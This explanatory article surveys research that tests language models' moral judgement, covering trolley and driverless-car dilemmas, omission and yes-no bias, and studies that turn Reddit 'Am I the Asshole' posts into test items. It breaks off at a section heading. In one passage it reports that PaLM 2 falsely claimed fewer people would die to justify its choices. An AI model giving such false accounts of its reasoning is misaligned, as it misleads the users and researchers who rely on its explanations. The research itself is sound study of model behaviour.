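# Testing language models' moral judgement with everyday dilemmas: omission bias, yes–no bias and the use of Reddit posts

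## What does it mean to measure a language model's moral judgement?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or whether a sister deserves an apology. Developers also build them into agents, systems that act on a user's behalf and may face moral choices. Researchers therefore test the models' moral judgements. They describe a dilemma to the model, ask what someone should do or who did wrong, and record its answer, called a verdict. Older tests used life-and-death thought experiments, while many newer ones use everyday dilemmas, which involve conflicts over family, work, friends or money. These often come from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole (AITA), where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly.

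Working out what a language model's moral verdict measures takes some knowledge of how the model produces an answer and how researchers design a test. It also takes a little psychology, because researchers have tested models for the same quirks that people show when they answer moral questions.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, by having it guess the next token (a word or part of a word) and adjusting it after each guess to make later guesses better. A model at this stage can continue almost any text, but Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* that it is poor at conversation. Developers therefore train it further, which is called fine-tuning. For ChatGPT, people wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the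 ideal assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Anthropic also trains its model, Claude, with a written set of principles. People decide how the ideal assistant should handle moral questions, so a chatbot's moral judgements may reflect those decisions as well as the text it was first trained on.

The prompt is the text that a user or researcher gives the model. In a moral test, it contains the story, the question and any instructions about the form of the answer. The model processes all of this as one text, so an instruction such as "answer in one word" can change the verdict, just as a detail of the story can.

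A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. At each step, it computes a probability for every word that might come next, and the software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. This process is called sampling. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.4, either may appear when the question is asked once, but about sixty of every hundred answers will be yes.

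In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) show how much a model's answers to the same question can vary. They used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. In 1,000 separate requests with identical wording, they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether to pull the lever. It answered yes in 41.5% of them and no in 30.7%, avoided a plain answer in 26.1% and refused to reply in 1.7%. Someone who asked only once might have received a clear yes or no and wrongly concluded that the model always answered that way. OpenAI's o1-mini, from the same year, answered yes 99.2% of the time, so a single request would nearly always have given its typical answer.

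### The parts of a test

A test of moral judgement consists of a scenario, a question, a set of permitted answers, and a standard to compare the answers with.

The scenario is the story the model is asked to judge. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' ethical competence. Just over half used artificial dilemmas such as trolley cases, about a third used invented everyday scenes, and a fifth used real cases, with some papers using more than one kind.

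Researchers have asked different questions about the same trolley story. Pfeffer and colleagues asked "Should I pull the lever?" In *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, human participants read about John, a man standing at the switch, and said whether it was "morally acceptable" for him to throw it. A person can think it acceptable for John to throw the switch without thinking that he ought to, and so might consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

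A model may be asked to answer yes or no, choose a point on a scale, pick one of several options, or write free text. A question that allows only a fixed set of answers is called a forced choice. This format makes answers easy to count but hides doubt, and models don't always follow it. Pfeffer and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer "only with Yes or No", but over a quarter of its replies to the trolley questions gave neither answer. How researchers handle such replies affects the result, because a percentage that excludes them describes only the replies that followed the format.

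Researchers most often compare a model's answers with those of other people or an expert, as did 52 of the 69 papers in a survey by Snoswell and colleagues. Snoswell and colleagues object to this practice, arguing that reasonable people disagree about most hard moral questions and that different ways of reducing a crowd's answers to one "correct" answer give different results. Some researchers compare reasons instead of verdicts. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), leading models wrote marking schemes for analyses of moral cases, which covered 83–89% of the considerations in schemes written by people.

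Researchers can also use a moral theory as the standard, as in the trolley tests below, or compare the model with itself, as 28 of the surveyed papers did in some way. Comparing the model with itself is attractive because it requires no correct answer. If two versions of a dilemma differ only in a morally irrelevant detail and the model's verdict changes, something other than the merits of the case caused the change.

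Tests that record a model's verdicts measure whether it gives acceptable answers, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), following work by Haas and colleagues, calls moral performance. Moral competence would mean giving those answers for morally appropriate reasons, and a model could imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related difficulty, that one model can give answers from several incompatible moral standpoints. "A model's moral judgement" is therefore shorthand for a pattern in its verdicts, whatever produces that pattern.

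### Trolleys, footbridges and driverless cars

The trolley problem is usually paired with the footbridge case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, killing him and saving the five. Both cases trade one life for five, yet people answer them differently. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% would divert the trolley and 51% would push the man. The visitors had chosen to take part, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the exact percentages are poor estimates for whole populations. In every country, though, more visitors would divert the trolley than push the man.

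Psychologists and philosophers use the pair to contrast two kinds of moral reasoning. Utilitarian reasoning judges an act by its results for everyone. In its classic form, as described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of good over bad. One death is a smaller loss than five, so a utilitarian who considers only these deaths would both pull the lever and push the man.

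In deontological reasoning, duties and rights limit what people may do, even in pursuit of the best result. One example in *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) is the traditional Catholic rule against ever intentionally killing an innocent person, which forbids the push.

Researchers often score the answers accordingly. *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents' Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, for instance, counts "yes, it is acceptable" as a utilitarian judgement and "no" as a deontological one in both cases. This scoring is rough, because many people who aren't utilitarians would also say yes to pulling the lever. The man on the bridge dies as the means of saving the five, while the worker on the side track dies as a foreseen side effect, so someone whose rule forbids only intentional killing can pull the lever without breaking that rule.

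*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) posed dilemmas of this kind about driverless cars. Its website showed visitors a car whose brakes had failed. In one example, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, and the site gathered 39.61 million decisions.

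A single click shows very little here, because the two groups differ in age, in whether they obeyed the law and in whether they were inside the car. But the site varied nine such factors across its scenarios, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each, averaged over the others. For example, the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing old ones. Preferences for sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer were also strong. One of the nine factors was whether the car stayed on course or swerved, so the researchers could separate a preference for staying on course from a preference about who should live.

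Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, turned these scenes into text and asked four models, now several generations old, to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to human preferences, though the models' preferences were often more extreme. Google's PaLM 2 slightly favoured sparing the smaller group, and when asked why, it often replied, falsely, that fewer people would die. Llama 2 gave a usable answer in only about 80% of scenarios. A larger version of it gave almost none, so Takemoto excluded that version from the results.

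### Omission bias in people

Psychologists had meanwhile been studying a different feature of moral choices, namely whether the person does something or lets something happen. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students to judge a tennis player called John, who is about to face a much better player, Ivan, in a final. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. John wants Ivan to fall ill in every ending, but in some he recommends the dressing and in others he says nothing when Ivan orders it unprompted.

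The students rated John's conduct from 0 (not immoral at all) down to −100, with all the endings side by side. Thirty-seven of them, or 65%, rated each silent ending as less bad than each ending in which John spoke. One student rated a silent ending as worse. Most of those who made the distinction and explained themselves clearly said that John did more to cause the illness when he spoke. One student said that when John stays silent "he just lets it grow".

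The students may have thought that John wanted the result more if he spoke up. To check, the researchers wrote a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it. Of 36 participants, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same whether he recommended the dressing or stayed silent. Ten of those 33 still judged the recommendation more immoral, a smaller share than before, and none judged the silence more immoral.

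A third story in the same article changed the default, which is what happens if the person deciding does nothing. Sam, a mechanic, sees a train rolling towards some workmen and can switch it to another track where others are working. In half of the endings, the train is heading for three men and the other track has two; in the rest, the numbers are reversed. Someone who cared only about the number of men at risk would rank the endings by that number alone. Of 32 participants with usable answers, 21 ranked switching the train towards three men below letting it roll towards three, and none did the opposite. Nine ranked switching below not switching, whichever track had more men.

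Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, looked at choices instead of blame. In their scenario, a flu will kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine prevents the flu but has fatal side effects. Ritov and Baron asked participants how many vaccine deaths per 10,000 they would accept, as a parent, and still vaccinate. Anyone trying only to keep the child alive should accept any number below ten. The average among 20 participants was about 5.5. When the deaths came from the vaccine sometimes failing to prevent the flu, instead of from side effects, the average rose to about 7.1. Ritov and Baron add that most participants in their studies and those of Spranca and colleagues showed no bias, so these averages do not describe a typical person.

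Psychologists call this pattern omission bias. The term covers both harsher blame for harmful acts than for harmful omissions and a reluctance to act. For tests of choices, it is useful to define the bias strictly, as a preference for inaction that persists when the default is reversed and doing nothing brings about the opposite outcome. Researchers have since reported such a preference in language models.

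The human finding has held up reasonably well. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis study with 313 people and showed each of them only one ending, so nobody could compare the version where John speaks with the one where he stays silent. Participants still judged the harmful act more immoral than the harmful omission, by a little under half a standard deviation. Philosophers disagree about whether "bias" is the right word for this difference.

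### How the form of a question shapes the answer

Critics of the vaccination studies, whose objections Jamison and colleagues review, suspected that the response scales were producing some of the effect. A later experiment in Ritov and Baron's own article gives this suspicion some support. They reversed the question, asking 40 participants how deadly the flu would have to be before they would give a vaccine that killed 10 children in 100,000. The average answer was 2,584 deaths in 100,000, or 258 times the risk of the vaccine. On the earlier scale, participants had on average required the flu to be not quite twice as deadly as the vaccine. A few huge answers could have inflated the later average, and the risks in the two experiments differed. But the earlier scale ran only from 0 to 10, so participants could not have expressed a ratio like 258 on it except by refusing all risk.

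Survey researchers have known for decades that the form of a question affects the answer. A well-known example is acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. Suppose a survey asks a random half of its respondents whether they agree that most people can be trusted, and the other half whether they agree that most people cannot. If 60% of each half agree, the total is 120%, so some of the agreement has nothing to do with trust. The usual remedy is to ask in both directions and combine the results, so that the tendency to agree cancels out.

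The trolley tests on language models lacked this safeguard. In the lever case, saving the greater number requires both taking action and saying "yes". o1-mini answered "yes" 99.2% of the time, which Pfeffer and colleagues read as a turn towards utilitarianism. That reading may be right, but a readiness to intervene or a bias towards the word "yes" could also explain the result. The footbridge results are evidence against a general habit of saying "yes", since o1-mini gave that answer to only 40.1% of requests there and GPT-4o never did. But GPT-4o answered "no" 89% of the time, which could reflect respect for the man's rights, a preference for inaction or a bias towards "no". To separate these explanations, researchers would need one version in which the trolley is already heading for the one person, so that doing nothing saves the five, and another that asks whether to leave the lever alone,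 so that "yes" means inaction. Pfeffer and colleagues used a single wording for each dilemma, though they present their work as a call for a larger programme of research.

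## Why use everyday dilemmas, and how does a Reddit post become a test item?

Reversing the default and rewording the question would make the trolley tests easier to interpret, but they would still be about a situation that hardly anyone needs advice on. Many researchers therefore use everyday dilemmas, often from the Reddit forum AITA.

### The case for everyday dilemmas

Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* that few people will ever allocate a kidney or sacrifice a stranger, but nearly everyone will have to deal with awkward in-laws at a wedding or a row about the office fridge. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that stylised dilemmas don't resemble the questions that users ask language models. They also suspect that people want advice most when a case is disputed, since they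 don't need a chatbot's help with clear-cut cases.

Everyday cases also carry social detail. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) reproduces a post in which the narrator's 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, asks the narrator to buy her emergency contraception. The shop keeps it in a locked case, so she would have to speak to staff. The narrator tells her to do it herself. To judge this, a reader has to consider what siblings owe each other, how urgent the errand is, and whether the refusal was a useful lesson or just unkind. The forum blamed the narrator, while the study's seven models split among four verdicts.

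Nguyen and colleagues add that people adjust their moral judgements to their audience, including an experimenter, whereas forum users are talking to their peers. They also point out that working out what the moral problem is can be much of the work, and in a trolley story the problem is already identified. Snoswell and colleagues call this "moral packaging" and found it in almost all of the evaluations they surveyed. AITA posts only partly avoid it, because the narrator has already picked out the details that seem to matter and told readers what to judge.

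This work uses the word "dilemma" loosely. Philosophers usually reserve it for cases where someone has a duty to do each of two things but can do only one. Nguyen and colleagues also count choices where neither option is a duty, but one would earn praise and the other blame.

### The case for keeping the trolleys

Stylised scenarios let researchers control which details vary. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, for example, uses the Moral Machine's nine factors to compare many models with people. Two real posts differ in dozens of ways at once, so if a model blames one narrator and clears another, researchers can't tell which detail made the difference. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) favours everyday narratives but acknowledges that Moral Machine designs provide valuable control.

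The older scenarios also come with human answers. Barabadi and colleagues gave models dilemmas that people had answered in earlier studies, keeping the original wording, options and rating scales. AITA posts have human answers too, but only from people who chose to comment.

Mistakes about life and death also matter more. *Do No Harm*, a forum post about steering the behaviour of Llama models, argues that an AI system that readily accepts collateral damage could pose catastrophic risks, even if its goals are good. A test made of everyday dilemmas tells researchers little about that risk. But a chatbot that advises millions of people could also do a lot of damage through small errors, which trolley problems are poorly suited to measure, so researchers have reason to use both kinds of test.

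### How the forum works

AITA had about 3 million members when Nguyen and colleagues described it, and over 22 million by the time Russo and colleagues studied it. A narrator writes a title that begins with "AITA", or with "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole") for something not yet done, and then describes the conflict. Other users comment, and those who want to judge include one of five labels.

| Label | Stands for | Is the narrator at fault? | Is the other party at fault? |
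|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the Asshole | Yes | No |
| NTA | Not the Asshole | No | Yes |
| ESH | Everyone Sucks Here | Yes | Yes |
| NAH | No Assholes Here | No | No |
| INFO | Not Enough Info | Unclear until the narrator explains more | Unclear until the narrator explains more |

NTA clears the narrator and also blames someone else. A reader who thinks that everyone behaved reasonably should choose NAH.

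Users vote comments up or down, and a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. After 18 hours, a bot finds the comment with the highest score and attaches its label to the post as the official verdict. This verdict can differ from the most common label. If forty comments are labelled NTA and ten YTA, but one of the ten has the highest score, the official verdict is YTA. Researchers who use the forum as a standard therefore have to choose between the top comment's label and the share of comments with each label.

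### What people post about

Nguyen and colleagues collected 108,307 posts from 2013 to April 2020. They used software to group the posts up to the end of 2019 into 70 clusters, based on which words tended to occur together. They then read samples, named the clusters and merged those with the same name. This left 47 topics, such as family, money, pets, roommates and religion, which covered about 94% of the posts. Communication and relationships were the largest. Manners was also a common topic, which suggests that narrators worry about how they did something as well as what they did. Medical dilemmas like those in television dramas had no topic of their own.

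Most posts combined topics. When Nguyen and colleagues showed new posts to paid participants, 59% of the answers included the topic that the software ranked first, and 82% included at least one of its top two. Some combinations are predictable, such as race and jokes. Others, such as restaurants and music, occurred together more often than chance would predict, although neither sounds like a moral subject. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the conflicts in such posts arise from a background of social expectations.

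The forum's moderators ban posts about violence, revenge, reproductive autonomy and conflicts with large social groups, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such problems arise in ordinary life. The verdicts also tend to favour the narrator. The official verdict was NTA ("not the asshole") on 65% of posts in 2018 and 55% in 2019.

Posts on the same topic can raise different moral issues. A quarrel about money, for example, may be about a lie or an unfair split. Yudkin and colleagues (2023) sorted posts by moral theme rather than topic. They labelled more than 300,000 posts with six themes: fairness and proportionality, feelings, harm and offence, honesty, relational obligation (what people owe each other as relatives, friends or partners), and social norms. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used these labels to train a classifier for each theme, to see which themes models and forum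 users mentioned when they explained their verdicts.

### From Scruples to chatbots

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) built the first large dataset of this kind, *Scruples*, from 32,766 posts from late 2018 and early 2019 and 626,714 judgements in the comments. They renamed the labels according to who was in the wrong: the author, the other person, everybody, nobody, or more information needed. They also counted the label in every direct reply, so a model could be used to predict how opinion was divided. In one example, a narrator had shut the door on an insurance salesperson, and all seven judgements put the salesperson in the wrong. Half of the posts had eight judgements or fewer, so many of these divisions are rough estimates.

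Lourie and colleagues trained the language models of the time on most of the posts and tested them on the rest. They used a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. The best model scored about 0.31 and people scored 0.49. The researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.71, because commenters disagree.

The models did much better on a simpler task, choosing the less ethical of two one-line actions. In one pair, the actions were telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five crowd workers who judged this pair thought the library request was worse. The best model scored 0.78 on the task, and people scored 0.80. Scores on a two-answer task and a five-answer task aren't directly comparable, but the gap between models and people almost disappeared.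 Lourie and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had more difficulty following a complicated story than making basic moral judgements.

Delphi, which followed in 2021, worked mainly with one-line situations. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements by crowd workers. Nguyen and colleagues note that some of the training material came from AITA. Delphi's answers could change sensibly with context. For example, it labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

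Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that Delphi matched crowd workers' labels on 92.8% of Norm Bank items it hadn't seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi, which had learned from a huge number of items in the same style. GPT-3, an older general model, rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when the researchers just added some examples to its prompt. The crowd workers were mostly educated, white Americans, so a match with their labels shows agreement with a narrow group.

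The public sent Delphi more than four million queries online. Some answers were absurd. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi judged it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors also found it fairly easy to get racist and sexist verdicts from it, and its website carried a disclaimer within days. Jiang and colleagues themselves list pervasive biases and limited cultural awareness among Delphi's failures.

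General-purpose chatbots then made a special moral model unnecessary for most of this research, because a researcher can give a chatbot a post and ask for a verdict without training anything. Of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, two date from 2020 and 34 from 2024. Researchers now use the older material as a source of test questions. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), for instance, tests models on both Norm Bank situations and AITA posts, and *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) has models discuss a post with each other before they settle on a label.

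### Three ways to turn a post into a test item

Researchers differ in how much of a post they show the model. An invented example shows what the choice involves:

> **AITA for leaving before my cousin had finished moving?** My cousin (27F) asked me (31M) to help her move on Saturday. I said yes but told her I HAD to leave at 2 because my band was playing that night. I turn up and she's packed nothing. At 2 the van was half full and she was crying. I left anyway. She had to pay $90 for another day with the van and wants me to split it. For context, she skipped my last two gigs. My mom says family comes first. AITA?

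Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave models the full text of 10,826 posts and the forum's definitions of its five labels, then asked for a label and a one-paragraph explanation. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same design, with a prompt that names the forum, lists the definitions, and asks for the label before the explanation.

This method keeps everything the narrator wrote, including the capital letters, the grudge about the gigs and the mother's opinion. The model can also divide the blame, for example by answering ESH on the grounds that the cousin should have packed and the narrator shouldn't have walked out on someone in tears. Models and commenters judge the same text, so researchers can compare their verdicts directly.

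Commenters can question the narrator and read the reply, but a model in this test that needs more information can only answer INFO. The prompt also reveals where the post came from, so the model may imitate the forum's habits or recall the thread from its training data. Sachdeva and van Nuenen tried to avoid recall by using posts from October 2022 to March 2023, which, as far as they could tell, were too recent to be in the models' training data.

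**A neutral retelling.** Russo and colleagues went further to hide the source. They started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell each one without the forum's language and structure. They then asked the same model three times whether the retelling seemed to come from AITA, and kept only those that it never recognised. Just 7.2% of the posts survived, leaving 1,618 dilemmas. A retelling of the example might read:

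> A 31-year-old man agrees to help his 27-year-old cousin move, after telling her that he must leave at two o'clock to perform in a concert. She has not packed, and at two the van is only half full. He leaves while she is crying. She pays $90 for a second day's van hire and asks him to share the cost.

The model has to say whether the main actor's behaviour is morally "ACCEPTABLE" or "UNACCEPTABLE" and explain why. Russo and colleagues took the human judgements from the comments, counting each NTA as "acceptable" and each YTA as "unacceptable". They kept the proportion of each judgement instead of just the winning verdict, and asked the model about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgements.

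The retelling keeps the main events but loses the narrator's voice. This version also leaves out the missed gigs and the mother, because whoever rewrites a post decides which details count. There is also no option for shared blame, so a model that would blame both cousins has to judge whether the man's part was bad enough to call unacceptable. Russo and colleagues dropped comments with the other three labels, which made up 1.4% of judgements by their count but about 16% in Scruples.

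A retelling can even obscure whose conduct is being judged. In one of Russo and colleagues' published examples, a restaurant supervisor writes up her younger sister, a 16-year-old cashier there, for breaking a rule the cashier didn't know about. A reader can't tell whether the cashier, the supervisor or someone else wrote the original post. The forum's users knew whom they were judging, but a model might reasonably judge the wrong person.

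**A short vignette with paired questions.** Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, used brief scenarios inspired by the forum. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the approach with someone who is on an important call while a roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the meeting to help, and the other asks whether you stay in the meeting rather than help. Anyone who answers "no" to both has contradicted themselves. The moving-day post could become:

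> You are helping your cousin move. You told her in advance that you would have to leave at two to perform in a concert. It is now two, the van is half full, and she is upset.

One version would end with "Do you leave?" and the other with "Do you stay?" These paired forms are identical except for the question. The researcher can also reverse the default. For example, you might already be on your way to the concert when your cousin rings in tears, and the question would be whether you turn back. Doing nothing would then mean going to the concert, whereas in the original vignette it meant staying with your cousin.

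These controls, which the trolley tests lacked, remove most of the story, including the cousin's failure to pack, the $90 and the family history. The question also changes from whether someone behaved badly to what you would do next. The answers to those two questions can differ, as they can with the differently worded trolley questions, so the forum's verdict on the original post can't serve as the human answer to the vignette. Cheung and colleagues instead compared the models with people who had answered the same kind of paired questions.

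## How closely do models' verdicts match those of Reddit users?

How closely models match Reddit users depends on the measure. Sachdeva and van Nuenen mainly checked whether a model gave the same verdict as the forum, while Russo and colleagues checked whether its repeated answers divided in the same proportions as the commenters' judgements. A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

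### Seven models and the official verdict

Alongside their 10,826 posts, Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected 476,183 comments that contained a clear verdict. They used the top comment's label as the forum's verdict on each post. They tested four commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's PaLM 2 Bison) and three small models that anyone could download (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma). All seven are now several generations old. Each model judged every post three times, except GPT-4, which judged each post twice because of the cost.

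| | Share of NTA verdicts | Share of YTA verdicts | Agreement with the forum | Agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 76.4% | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 12.7% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Gemma | 60.8% | 14.7% | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 | 1% | 79.2% | −0.29 | 0.37 |
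| Mistral | 7.6% | 6.2% | −0.52 | 0.71 |

The last two columns give Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for matches by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when two sets of verdicts match no more often than chance would predict. The correction matters because most official verdicts are NTA ("not the asshole"). A program that answered NTA to every post would match the forum 76.4% of the time, but its alpha would be slightly below zero.

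GPT-4's verdicts came closest to the forum's. It used NTA and YTA ("you're the asshole") about as often as the forum did, but often for different posts (alpha = 0.34).

The negative figures partly reflect how the models used the labels. Llama 2 blamed only the narrator in 79.2% of its verdicts, whatever the post was about. Mistral mostly chose NAH ("no assholes here", 39.4%) or ESH ("everyone sucks here", 35.5%). Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that its explanations dwelt on whether anyone deserved to be called an asshole, but on the forum the word only means that someone is at fault. Mistral may therefore have misinterpreted the labels rather than judged people's conduct differently.

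The exact values of alpha need some caution. Mistral's published alpha is −0.52, but the usual version for unordered categories couldn't fall below about −0.37 given how often Mistral and the forum used each label, even if they disagreed on every post. The calculation therefore seems to have treated the labels as points on a numerical scale, which makes some mismatches count more than others. The broad ranking is more trustworthy than the exact values, because GPT-4's label shares were also closest to the forum's, and those of Llama 2 and Mistral were furthest away.

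### One post, four verdicts

The models disagreed, for example, about the post whose narrator wouldn't buy emergency contraception for her anxious sister. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed the narrator for a lack of empathy. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 blamed the sister, on the grounds that nobody was obliged to run the errand for her and that she needed to learn to cope. GPT-4 and Mistral blamed neither sister. Gemma blamed both, although its explanation mostly defended the narrator.

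Most of the models' explanations described the same tension between supporting the sister and encouraging her to face her fears, but they differed on which mattered more. The writer of the forum's top comment instead focused on the stakes, arguing that refusing to buy a coffee might teach an anxious person something, but refusing to buy emergency contraception was dangerous. The models' explanations hardly mentioned the stakes. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose the post because it was short and divided the models, so it isn't typical.

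Across all the posts, the models' verdicts matched each other about as poorly as they matched the forum's. The closest pair, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2, had an alpha of 0.33. Each model's own verdicts were more consistent than that across repeated runs, even those of Llama 2, the least consistent model. Random variation from sampling therefore can't account for most of the disagreement between models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen attribute the disagreement to differences in training data and in how developers trained the models to behave.

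More consistent models didn't agree more with the forum. Claude Haiku was the most consistent of the seven, but its agreement with the forum was almost the same as that of GPT-3.5, which changed its verdicts far more often.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also compared the number of models that chose each label, out of seven, with the share of commenters who chose it. On most posts, three to five models chose the same label. The more models chose NTA, the larger the share of commenters who had chosen it, and the same was true of YTA. Repeated answers from a single model showed a similar pattern for the four commercial models, but not for Llama 2 or Gemma.

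The researchers conclude that a group of models can reproduce the forum's consensus even though the models disagree with one another. Their evidence is averages over many posts, which support only the weaker conclusion that when several models agree, the forum probably leaned the same way. The averages don't show how often a vote among the seven models would have produced the official verdict.

### Which moral themes the explanations invoke

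According to the theme classifiers that Sachdeva and van Nuenen trained, models invoked harm most often and feelings least often. The models appealed more to fairness and less to feelings than the writers of the forum's top comments did. PaLM 2 relied less on harm than the other models did, and more on what people owe their relatives, friends and partners.

Some themes in the explanations tended to accompany particular verdicts. GPT-4 chose NTA about 15% more often when it invoked fairness. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Haiku and the forum's users chose NTA less often when they invoked feelings, with a drop of nearly 30% for Claude Haiku. Most models' verdicts differed little when they invoked honesty.

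These correlations don't establish that a concern for fairness led GPT-4 to clear narrators. A model might reach NTA for some other reason and then describe the verdict in terms of fairness. The classifiers were also trained to recognise themes in posts rather than in explanations, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen checked only about 100 of the predictions by hand.

### Matching a divided crowd

An official verdict doesn't show how far the commenters disagreed. In one thread reproduced in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, 54% of the verdicts blamed the narrator and 46% didn't, but a single label would record only YTA. It would also omit that only 39% of the comments on the majority side expressed certainty, compared with 90% on the minority side.

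The proportions that Russo and colleagues kept avoid this problem. Their 1,618 rewritten posts, which they call the Moral Dilemma Dataset, come with 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma. With an equal number of answers from each model, they calculated for every dilemma:

> gap = | share of people answering "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that are "acceptable" |

The vertical bars mean that the gap measures the size of the difference, regardless of direction. A gap of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 is the largest possible mismatch.

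Suppose 40 people judge the man who left his cousin's move to play in a concert, and 24 of them, or 0.60, call his conduct acceptable. A model that answers "acceptable" in 38 of 40 attempts has a share of 0.95, so its gap is 0.35. A second model answers "acceptable" in 18 of 40 attempts, so its share is 0.45 and its gap is 0.15. The first model would pass a test based on majorities despite its larger gap, while the second would fail because most people said "acceptable" and it usually didn't.

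Averaged over all the dilemmas, the gap was about 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models. The 2025 version of the study also lists gaps for individual models, from 0.23 for OpenAI's o1 to 0.34 for Databricks' Dbrx. The three Claude models in that list have gaps between 0.29 and 0.33, slightly larger than the 0.28 reported for Claude models overall.

A panel of models matched Reddit users' verdicts best, with a gap of 0.22. The researchers sent each request to a randomly chosen model and pooled the answers. Since different models often favour different verdicts, the pooled answers were more mixed than those of a single model.

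Adding randomness to a model's word choice also brought its verdicts closer to those of Reddit users. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable word, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the gap from 0.34 to 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.41 to 0.29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the mismatch at temperature 0 therefore came from always picking the most probable word, not from the probabilities the model had computed.

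Russo and colleagues also tested whether the models were answering as a different sort of person. They told models to respond as Reddit users of particular ages and genders, or as users with profiles inferred from commenters' activity elsewhere on Reddit. Neither approach did better than using the GPT models without a persona.

### What an average gap of 0.25 means

A gap of 0.25 is hard to judge without a baseline. Russo and colleagues measured consensus as the share of commenters on the larger side, and sorted the dilemmas into five groups of almost equal size, from 50–60% consensus up to 90–100%, so average consensus was about 75%. That average is enough to estimate how two simple programs would score, one that always gives the majority's answer and one that tosses a coin each time.

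| Program | Gap at 95% consensus | Gap at 55% consensus | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority's answer | 0.05 | 0.45 | about 0.25 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.45 | 0.05 | about 0.25 |

Both programs would do about as well as the best GPT models, although one always gives the majority's verdict and the other gives verdicts that don't depend on the dilemma. The average alone therefore can't show whether a model understands what people think.

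Models came close to the human proportions when at least 90% of commenters agreed. The gap grew as consensus fell, reaching about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.3 for the panel in the most divided cases. This pattern is much closer to the program that follows the majority than to the coin. Russo and colleagues found that even the best models often kept giving the same answer to a divisive dilemma.

### A narrower set of values

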